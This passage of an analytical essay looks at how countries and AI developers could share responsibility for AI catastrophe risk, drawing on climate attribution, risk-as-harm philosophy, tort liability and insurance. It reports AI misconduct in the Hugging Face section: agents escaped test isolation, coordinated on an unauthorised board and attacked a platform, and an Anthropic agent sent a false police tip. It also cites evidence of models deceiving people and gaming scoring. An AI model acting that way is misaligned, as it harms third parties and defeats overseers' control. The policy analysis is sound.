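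The extra heat trapped by carbon dioxide rises roughly with the logarithm of its concentration. Country A's share of the two countries' combined contribution is therefore 73% under the first-in rule, 77% under the last-in rule, and 75% under both the Shapley rule and simple proportion. First-in contributions add up to about 108% of the actual effect and last-in contributions to about 92%. For the two AI developers, the equivalent sums are 67% and 133%. The carbon calculation also overstates how much the rules disagree about temperature, because it omits the offsetting change in how much carbon dioxide oceans and forests absorb.

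Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, examined this problem for the Brazilian Proposal of 1997. They showed that there is no single correct way to divide the warming, because parts of the climate system are non-linear, so accountants have to choose a method. The choice most affects the relative shares of countries that emitted at different times. Counting each tonne by the heat it trapped when it entered an atmosphere with less carbon dioxide gives early industrialisers larger shares than counting every tonne at today's rate.

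In the example of 105 and 35 parts, country A's share is 79% if all its emissions came first and 71% if they came second. If the same chronological rule applied to the two AI developers, the first to start would be assigned 4 points of risk and the second 8, so A's share would be a third if it started first and two-thirds if it started second. Going first increases a country's share of warming, because each new tonne adds slightly less heat than the last, but reduces its share of AI risk, because the race begins only when a second developer arrives.

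## Responsibility for a risk that has not yet caused harm

Climate accountants measure warming that has already happened. No AI catastrophe has happened, so an account of AI risk has to divide the probability of one among countries. A country could object that it owes nothing for a past risk that never caused harm. Whether that objection works depends on what lasting effects the risk had, and on whether exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if they are never harmed.

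### Stocks and hazards

A stock is a quantity that builds up and stays until something removes it, such as carbon dioxide in the air. A hazard is the chance that something goes wrong during a given period, such as the chance of a crash on a journey. When the journey ends safely, that chance is gone.

A country that emits 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year emits 50 billion tonnes in ten years. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, that adds about 0.02°C, nearly all of which remains if the country then stops emitting.

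Now suppose that AI development carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%, so the risk over the decade is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If the decade passes safely, that 9.6% risk is gone, and people starting the next decade at the same yearly risk face 9.6% again. An AI version of the table of emissions since 1850 would therefore add up risks that no longer exist, though it might help in judging who behaved badly.

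A safe decade is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If an observer initially thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, ten safe years reduce the probability that it is 1% only from 50% to about 48%. This is because even a 1% yearly risk usually produces a safe decade. A government therefore can't show that its developers were careful just by pointing out that nothing went wrong.

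### What past AI work leaves behind

The contrast with carbon is less sharp than it appears from these numbers, because AI developers' work also has lasting effects. Other developers can use their published methods, anyone can run the models they release, and the chips they install remain available for the next project. A company that speeds up may also push its rivals to speed up for years afterwards.

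The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, gives a simple way to combine a hazard with a stock. In Leigh's model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of potentially dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. A year of AI development then creates some risk that year and also changes A and D for later years.

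In the example above, suppose that ten years of work raise the yearly risk from 1% to 2%. The decade passes without a catastrophe, so its own 9.6% risk is over. But the risk over the next decade is now 18.3% instead of 9.6%, even if nobody makes AI any more dangerous. This increase of 8.7 percentage points is the closest thing in AI to carbon left in the air, and an accountant could in principle divide it among the countries whose work produced it.

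Some parts of this legacy last longer than others. Published methods outlast chips, and competitive pressure could ease quickly if the leading developers agreed to slow down. Some of the work also adds to D. For example, a developer that publishes a way to detect deceptive models makes later years safer. A single paper can add to both stocks.

Climate responsibility covers future harm as well as past harm. Seas will keep rising for centuries because of carbon dioxide already in the air. Emissions also make it more likely that the climate will pass tipping points, thresholds beyond which a large system such as an ice sheet changes in ways that are hard to reverse. Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds are, so here an emitter imposes a risk on others much as an AI developer does. But climate negotiators can point to more than a degree of warming that has already occurred, while an account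 of AI catastrophe risk has to rely almost entirely on harm that is uncertain.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Many people think that a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those he harmed, as Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* Tort law, which covers civil claims for injury and loss, generally also requires harm. If exposing people to risk is itself a harm, a country could owe compensation for AI risk even if no catastrophe occurs.

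Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, tests the idea on a case in which nobody gets hurt. A woman is asleep when her housemate plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her. The gun does not fire, and the housemate never does it again. Suppose too that the sleeper never finds out, so she suffers no fear or distress. Almost everyone agrees that the housemate did something seriously wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether the housemate harmed the sleeper.

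*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) argues that a risk that has not yet caused harm is itself a harm. Rowe and Bowen present her argument as follows.

1. To harm people is to set back their legitimate interests.
2. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. They prefer not to face them, and thwarting that preference lowers their welfare.
3. The housemate exposes the sleeper to an unwanted risk.
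4. The housemate therefore harms the sleeper, whether or not the gun fires.

If Finkelstein is right, a country whose developers ran a 1% risk of catastrophe last year harmed nearly everyone on Earth, even though no catastrophe occurred.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects to the second premise. He argues that a risk is not harmful in itself, because people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one. Bowen replies that this is what it means to base welfare on desires, and that a risk can still harm someone who minds it, even if it doesn't harm someone who is indifferent. With this reply, the argument still works for the sleeper but is awkward to apply to AI. Some people would gladly accept a small risk of catastrophe for new medicines, so the harm would depend on the preferences of billions of individuals.

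A student essay in *Lex Loci 2013* sets out Perry's other objection. If earlier events fix everything that happens, as determinism holds, a fully informed observer could tell from the start which exposures would end in injury. The other exposures would never have set back anyone's interests. Finkelstein answers that this matters only if bad outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute. Bowen adds that people can know all the relevant facts before a choice without knowing how it will turn out. The sleeper, for example, could know that one chamber in six is loaded without knowing which one is next.

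John Oberdiek, also a legal philosopher, bases the harm on autonomy instead of desire.

1. To direct their own lives, people need an adequate range of acceptable options.
2. A risk can make an option unsafe and so take it away. If someone lays a trap on a path, a walker no longer has the option of using that path safely.
3. Taking away safe options sets back a person's interest in autonomy, which is a harm even if it isn't a material one.

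This explanation fits the sleeper awkwardly, because she is not choosing anything at the time. It fits a global risk better, because nobody can escape a worldwide catastrophe by moving to another country, whereas a family can move away from a flood plain.

Rowe rejects both accounts. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, so Rowe imagines a woman who aims a revolver at an unsuspecting man on a park bench. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but that chamber holds a blank. The risk is one in six on her evidence, but the man is in no danger. Rowe argues that a trap makes a path unsafe, but the woman's belief takes no options away from anyone.

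Finkelstein's account uses objective chances, so Rowe tests it with a lottery machine that spins twenty balls and fires a gun at a man if it draws number 13. There is no risk before the machine starts, and the outcome is settled once it has drawn a ball, so any harm would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor can tell that number 13 won't come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after the man's interests would pay nothing to remove the risk, but removing it would be worth something if the risk were itself a harm.

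No such predictor exists for AI, and a guardian who didn't know the outcome would give up a great deal to stop the machine. Rowe responds that the supposed harm then depends on the guardian's ignorance, which brings back the problem with Oberdiek's account.

Rowe allows that the housemate may still have acted wrongly, because people can wrong others by gambling with their lives, even if the gamble leaves those people no worse off. Bowen likewise concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases, so its moral importance must come from something else. On either view, a developer that recklessly endangers the world can be culpable before any catastrophe occurs.

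Compensation is harder to justify. Adler argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) that merely raising the statistical chance of injury should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if tort and criminal law require harm. The philosopher David McCarthy holds instead that people can be liable for the risks they impose. Handfield and Pisciotta defend him in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* against Perry and others who consider such theories incompatible with negligence law.

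But remedial responsibility includes more than compensation. Even if the housemate owes the sleeper no money, she still has a duty to get rid of the gun. Similarly, a country could owe the world safety inspections and tighter controls without owing anyone damages for last year's risk. The dispute over whether risk is a harm therefore matters much less for duties of prevention than for claims for compensation.

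### Consent and fair exchange

If risking people's lives wronged them every time, nobody could drive to work. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson deals with this problem in terms of rights:

1. Everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk.
2. If the right had no exceptions, ordinary social life would be impossible.
3. Others may therefore override it, but only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

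Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from roads. The sleeper gains nothing from her housemate's game, so the game fails Hansson's test. Frontier AI falls between the two. A patient whose doctor uses an AI model for diagnosis gets something in return for the risk. A farmer with no electricity may get very little, although a catastrophe could kill them both. Even if the benefits eventually reach the farmer, the system may not be equitable while a few companies and their investors take most of the gains and make all the decisions.

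One objection to Hansson's test is that people disagree about what counts as equitable, so they would still disagree about which risks pass it. But under the test, a country would at least have to justify the risk it creates by showing that people elsewhere benefit too and have some protection against bearing more than their share of the risk.

Consent would be a simpler justification. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 1% risk of death if the patient agrees to it, and the housemate's game would be easier to justify if the sleeper had agreed to it beforehand. AI developers can't ask eight billion people, and requiring unanimous agreement would let any one person block any risky technology. People who accept a chatbot's terms of service can't consent for their neighbours. Governments could agree to a level of risk on behalf of their citizens, but no treaty sets out how much risk from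 frontier AI its parties accept.

### Moral luck

Rowe describes a drunk driver who swerves and narrowly misses a pedestrian. Suppose another driver, just as drunk, makes the same swerve a second later and kills someone. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases where how much blame someone deserves seems to depend on things outside their control. Many people believe both that the second driver deserves more blame and that nobody deserves blame for bad luck, but these beliefs conflict.

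Distinguishing culpability from causal responsibility removes part of the conflict. Both drivers made the same choice on the same evidence, so there is a good case that they are equally culpable. But only the second driver caused a death, and the victim's family has a claim against that driver that nobody has against the first. Someone who thinks outcomes affect blame itself will not accept this solution, but even on that view the first driver still deserves some blame.

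If an AI system destroyed human civilisation, nobody could hold its developer responsible. Developers can therefore be judged for running that risk only if the disaster has not happened, and if luck excused them, no developer would ever answer for it. Drunk driving is different because courts still function after a crash and can punish the driver, so waiting to see who causes harm is a workable policy.

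### Whether there is a safe allowance

Climate negotiators can discuss fair shares of a carbon budget because a limit on warming translates into a limit on tonnes of carbon dioxide. For example, allowing another 0.1°C of warming from carbon dioxide means allowing about 220 billion more tonnes. Each tonne emitted permanently uses up part of the budget.

A budget for AI risk might allow a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century, or about 0.01% a year if spread evenly. A developer that created a 1% risk in a single year would use up the whole century's budget.

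Carbon that a country has emitted still counts against the budget, but a risk that has passed without causing harm no longer threatens anyone. A government could therefore argue each January that the full 1% is available again because the world has survived. If it took a 1% risk every year on that reasoning, the risk over the century would be 63%. To prevent this, the parties would have to count past risks against later allowances.

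They would also have trouble dividing the allowance, because nobody can measure a probability of catastrophe the way inspectors measure fuel. And when developers race, their combined risk can exceed the sum of their separate risks. In the earlier example, two developers that each create a 4% risk alone create 12% together, so the total could exceed the budget even if each kept within its own limit.

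Carbon emissions and AI risk also differ morally. The case for equal shares of a carbon budget is that everyone needs energy, and some of it will cause emissions until clean sources replace fossil fuels. Nobody has a comparable need to endanger other people with frontier models, so a developer would have to justify any allowance above zero by the benefits of its work.

Economists disagree about how much risk those benefits, which may be very large, could justify. The Australian Treasury lecture discusses a model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which, under some assumptions, a typical person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. Leigh compares such technology to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it. He also cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that, under some assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing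 AI's existential risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Jones's approach doesn't require agreement on a safe allowance, because it compares the cost of each further reduction in risk with the value of the lives it protects.

### Why compensation may be impossible

Human extinction would leave no one to pay compensation or receive it. People who might have been born later would have lost the most, but as Leigh notes, they can't sue for damages or buy insurance. A lesser catastrophe could leave survivors with good claims but no working courts to hear them.

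Even with working courts, a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate its victims fully. For example, a company worth $500 billion might run a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. If that damage occurred, the company could pay for at most 5% of it.

- The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion.
- The most the company can lose is $500 billion, so the expected cost to the company is $0.5 billion.
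- A precaution that costs $2 billion and removes the risk would be a bargain for society but a loss for the company.

Doubling the possible damage to $20 trillion would not change the company's calculation, because it would be bankrupt in either case.

Insurance can raise the amount available to victims, but only up to a limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a cap on the largest possible loss among the standard conditions for insuring a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion, in whole or in large part. At $1 million per death, one million deaths would cost $1 trillion, fifty times that amount. Governments can pay far more than insurers, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that existential risks make governments judgment-proof too, meaning that they could not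 pay the damages they owed.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes a cap on AI developers' liability, modelled on the law for nuclear power stations, and notes that a company's solvency already limits what it pays. A legal cap therefore changes less than it seems to. The same reasoning counts against waiting for a catastrophe and then dividing the cost among countries, because a government that expects not to pay the full cost has too little reason to prevent the catastrophe.

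### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge a developer for the risk of a catastrophe when the developer's AI causes a smaller, related harm, because they can't charge the developer after a catastrophe happens.

The proposal starts with strict liability, under which those who cause harm must pay even if they took reasonable care. American courts already apply it to activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. For most other accidents the victim must prove negligence, which Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues is too narrow a test for AI. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. In an AI case, a court would similarly ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, and might never consider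 whether it should have built the model.

Weil would then add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial and manipulating people into taking part, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The drug company never wanted the system to deceive anyone. The patients could claim for their injuries, but the case would also show that someone had deployed an AI system that would deceive and coerce people, which a more capable system might do with far worse results. The court would estimate that larger risk and increase the damages to account for it.

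How well punitive damages work depends on how often near misses occur. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable loss. If that maximum is $20 billion, they could cover $20 trillion of damage. With ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover only $200 billion, which is too little to deter the worst risks.

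The proposal faces legal obstacles in the United States. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges in his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that no precedent exists for basing them on injuries that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with their models' dangerous capabilities, so that a cautious insurer can influence their plans before training begins.

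Trout doubts that the charges would work. Smaller harms that reliably indicate uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the connection between the two erratically. A developer might then expect a more reliable return from hiring good lawyers than from safety research. Trout would instead have the government charge a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts' risk estimates. The government could charge this fee without waiting for a near miss, but experts would have to be able to estimate the risk of something that has never happened.

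Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts this objection and would make the charge depend heavily on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one.

The proposal would hold companies responsible, but would reach some contributors to the risk much more easily than others. Weil argues that people can often trace an AI harm to one system and its developer, unlike the damage from a tonne of carbon. But he concedes that nobody could successfully sue a developer for publishing a model that helped rivals catch up and pushed the leaders into carelessness. Liability would therefore leave out much of the extra risk from racing, which Shapley shares are designed to divide. It is also a poor way to influence governments, which generally have legal immunity and respond more to political pressure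 than to financial loss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

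The attack lasted about two and a half days. Five customer datasets were accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until nearly a week later, according to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was unprecedented and an important moment for AI safety.

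On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its agents broke into foreign government databases of sensitive health information, among other places. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

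OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The company had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls, and said it was tightening isolation and monitoring. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The incident did modest damage, but Bonta's legal claims do not require him to prove a catastrophe or settle whether a risk is a harm. He argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares, and asks the court to order the company to end it. Such an order would impose a duty to prevent harm, like the housemate's duty to get rid of the gun.

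He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on how the court counted violations and would not measure the risk of catastrophe. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, and $5 billion if the court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each one.

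A court following Weil's proposal would have to estimate that risk. If the failures at OpenAI carried a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the charge would be $10 million. At one in a thousand, it would be $10 billion. The public record doesn't show which estimate is closer, or whether the chance was zero because the agents were focused only on a test.

Strict liability would at least spare victims having to prove carelessness. Porcaro considers the break-in a perfect example of an activity that deserves it, but notes that American courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm, not data theft. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for strict liability but warns that it could discourage open-source development. A bipartisan group of senators has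 called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Near misses could give an account of AI risk something to count in each country, but the counts would depend on how carefully developers check for them and how much they disclose. According to Bonta's suit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. Anthropic reported in October that one of its agents had filled in visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. Kahn writes that the company seems to have found out only months later, while combing through old logs. A country whose developers keep good logs and publish what they find would therefore look more dangerous than one whose developers never check.

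## What contributors knew, and whether ignorance excuses them

Many philosophers who think polluters should pay make an exception for old emissions. A mill owner who burned coal in 1860 could not have known that he was warming the planet, so they consider it unfair to charge his country for the result today. The usual cutoff for this ignorance is 1990, so the exception would cover more than half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850.

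Unlike early carbon emitters, AI developers and governments publicly discussed the risk of catastrophe before any had happened. Whether they are culpable depends partly on what people ought to do when experts disagree about a danger.

### The argument from ignorance

Bowman (2015), in *Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, sets out the argument before attacking it.

1. Before about 1990, emitters could reasonably be unaware that their emissions caused harm.
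2. People who are reasonably unaware of a harm they cause are not morally responsible for it.
3. Nobody should have to pay for a harm without being morally responsible for it.
4. Emitters therefore owe nothing for the harm from their emissions before 1990.

Bowman illustrates the middle steps with a villain who rigs Jack's phone so that pressing "send" sets off a bomb. Jack, who has no way of knowing this, presses it, and the explosion injures several people. He caused their injuries, but it seems wrong to make him pay for them.

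The 1990 date comes from the first IPCC report. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, lists other candidates, including 1896, when the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published a paper on how carbon dioxide affects ground temperatures. Kingston, in *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions*, gives that paper little weight. Arrhenius expected human emissions to take thousands of years to have an effect, and other scientists rejected his theory within a few years.

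Kingston defends the excuse by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle usually has to give it back. The buyer knew the bicycle was worth something and was wrong only about who owned it, which Kingston calls local ignorance. Early emitters did not know they were using up anything. Even in 1950, fossil fuels accounted for less than 1% of the carbon released each year, and the rest came from a natural cycle that seemed stable. Kingston calls this systemic ignorance and considers it a better excuse.

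### Excusing blame and cancelling a debt

Some philosophers reply that early industrialists should have known better. Alexa Zellentin argues that they had some sign that industry threatened the environment in ways they could neither foresee nor fully control. This might justify an earlier date, but Bowman points out that there must be some date before which nobody could have known about climate change.

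Others accept that emitters were ignorant but argue that they still owe compensation. If the new hose on a washing machine bursts, the owner is not to blame but may still have to pay for damage to the ceiling below. Strict liability would treat emitters the same way. Kingston objects that the law usually reserves strict liability for dangerous or unusual activities, and burning coal was an ordinary activity. He also cites the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf's condition that people should have notice beforehand that they will be liable for the damage, which early emitters did not have.

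Butt's own reply depends on what emitters would have done if they had known. He imagines a company that makes a pesticide from either of two ingredients, X and Y, depending on which is easier to buy. The company learns that X makes people ill and carries on using both. Y, which had passed extensive tests, later turns out to be just as harmful. The company is not to blame for the illnesses from Y. But it can't honestly claim that it would have stopped using Y if it had known, because it knew about X and kept using it. Butt concludes that the company should bear the costs of the harm from both.

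He thinks the industrial powers were like this company. Many of them were subjugating other peoples at the time, and concern for those peoples' descendants would hardly have stopped them burning coal. When they did learn of the harm, most kept burning it. Bowman notes that American emissions rose by about 5% between 1990 and 2012.

Continuing to emit after 1990 is weaker evidence than it looks, since it is harder for a country to give up coal it already runs on than to decide not to start using it. Butt acknowledges this, and also that governments acted quickly in 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer. He relies on the colonial record and the later emissions together.

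Bowman goes further, arguing that people can be morally responsible for harm they did before they knew they were causing it. In his example, Sarah cooks a soup whose fumes, unknown to her, are poisoning her neighbour, and she keeps cooking after she finds out. Bowman holds her responsible for the earlier harm too, because her later choice shows that the soup mattered more to her than the neighbour all along. The philosopher Simon Caney objects to this kind of reasoning. He argues that people should have a fair chance to act correctly, and that it is unjust to treat them as wrongdoers because of what they would have done had they known.

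Caney's objection is stronger against Bowman than against Butt, who doesn't claim that ignorant emitters deserve blame. Butt argues only about who should bear a cost that someone has to bear, and it is hard to see why the victim should. Kingston answers that neither the emitter nor the victim has to. Governments pay for disaster relief out of general funds, and they could pay for the damage from old emissions, each according to its wealth.

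### Warnings about AI

Several leaders of AI developers described a possible catastrophe and went on building AI, which shows how they acted when they knew of the risk. In a 2015 essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman wrote of a possible AI that doesn't care about people either way but "wipes us out" while pursuing some other goal. He co-founded OpenAI later that year.

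In May 2023 Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Anthropic head Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that hundreds of prominent people signed it.

That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union similarly acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) assigns developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. Of the AI chip industry's main suppliers, the Netherlands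 and South Korea are among the listed countries, but Taiwan is not.

The companies also attended. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among those that met the next day with leaders of a smaller group of countries, which included the United States but not China.

The summit also led to a regular scientific review. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They list China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those companies knew of a specific danger in their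 own products. A government concedes much less by nominating an expert, since the review does not necessarily represent any government's views.

Some of the bluntest warnings now come from inside AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under control, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

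Kingston was writing only about climate, but his reasons for not holding early emitters strictly liable mostly fail for AI. Many people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models, so training them is not an everyday activity like burning coal. Developers have also been warned of the danger, though it is less clear that they have been warned they might have to pay. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention compensation or say how countries should share costs. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, counts loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers should identify and report, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes, but requiring developers to report incidents does not by itself require them to pay for the damage.

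### What AI researchers expect

Company heads may have reasons to exaggerate the power of their products. Surveys of researchers are a broader guide to what people in the field believed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the cause varied between three randomly chosen groups.

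| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should be no higher than the first, because losing control of an AI system is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The median doubled instead, which suggests that many respondents were giving a rough impression, not a calculated probability. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects, citing a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

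Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a skewed sample less likely but doesn't rule it out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer because he thought the questions presupposed an existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

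Individuals' estimates are even harder to compare. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10–25%, which could include disasters most people survive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% the same year. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives his figure as 50%.

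### The case that nobody knows

A developer could answer that these numbers are opinions and that other experts disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That is less than a thousandth of Hubinger's figure. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

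Most AI researchers also worry more about things other than existential risk. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 of them what one thing worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This need not conflict with the earlier survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for probabilities conceals how uncertain they are, and the wide range of estimates supports this.

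Climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide in the air and temperatures on the ground. Researchers have no comparable way to measure the risk of AI catastrophe, and the experiments that come closest are hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds some emerging evidence that models deceive people strategically and exploit flaws in how developers score them. The evidence that models understand their own situation is much more contested. The review rates the overall case for loss of control as weak, but attributes this to immature testing methods and does not conclude that the risk is low.

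AI differs from climate here, but less so if responsibility for emissions is counted from 1990. The first IPCC report, published that year, stated with certainty that human emissions were increasing the greenhouse gases in the air, but scientists could not yet say with confidence that those emissions had caused the warming measured so far. Philosophers who choose 1990 therefore don't require proof of harm, only a well-understood way in which harm would come about. Experts still dispute how AI would cause a catastrophe. Developers have known since at least 2023 that one might be possible, but they don't understand how it would happen as well as governments after 1990 understood how carbon dioxide warms the planet.

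### Whether a disputed danger is enough

Suppose ten engineers inspect a dam above a town of 50,000 people. Nine see no danger, and one puts the chance of collapse in the next ten years at 10%. If the owner gives each opinion equal weight, the chance is 1% and the expected number of deaths is 500. She could lower the water by a few metres and lose some electricity, but she does nothing because the experts disagree.

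Most people would blame her even if the dam held, provided the tenth engineer had a reason for his estimate. She could ignore him if he had only dreamt of a flood, but if he had photographed cracks, she should at least have had someone look at them. The quality of the reason matters more than the number of engineers who share it. The evidence about AI falls between these two cases, and has been closer to the photograph since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

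The precautionary principle applies similar reasoning to whole countries. Under the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That version concerns the environment and applies to AI only by analogy. It rules out the dam owner's excuse, though it doesn't require anyone to stop an activity.

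Strict versions of the precautionary principle forbid a risky activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that they forbid everything, because doing nothing has risks too. Halting AI, for example, might delay a cure for a disease. Awareness of a disputed danger is therefore a poor reason to blame every developer who continued.

The amount of precaution required depends on how likely the harm is. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The table applies his rule to a precaution that removes one-hundredth of the risk of human extinction, valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each.

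| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Most the precaution could cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, roughly Hubinger's figure | 800 million | $8 trillion |
| 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range | 800,000 | $8 billion |
| One in a billion | 8 | $80,000 |

Even at the top of LeCun's range, a developer that skipped a few million dollars' worth of useful safety tests would be negligent. The last row shows why the sceptics' exact view matters, since "below 0.01%" could mean almost any smaller probability. It also shows a weakness of the method, which is that a made-up probability can justify almost any expense if enough lives are at stake. The rule is therefore useful only when there is some evidence behind the number.

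Sincerely dismissing the danger of AI does not by itself excuse a developer. A company that knows that well-informed people fear a catastrophe has a duty to look into it, and if it avoids doing so, it is culpable for its ignorance. Otherwise, such a company would have an excuse that Anthropic lacks merely because its leaders dismissed the danger. Anthropic's leaders have said plainly that AI might kill everyone, so they can't plead ignorance and must instead justify continuing to develop it.

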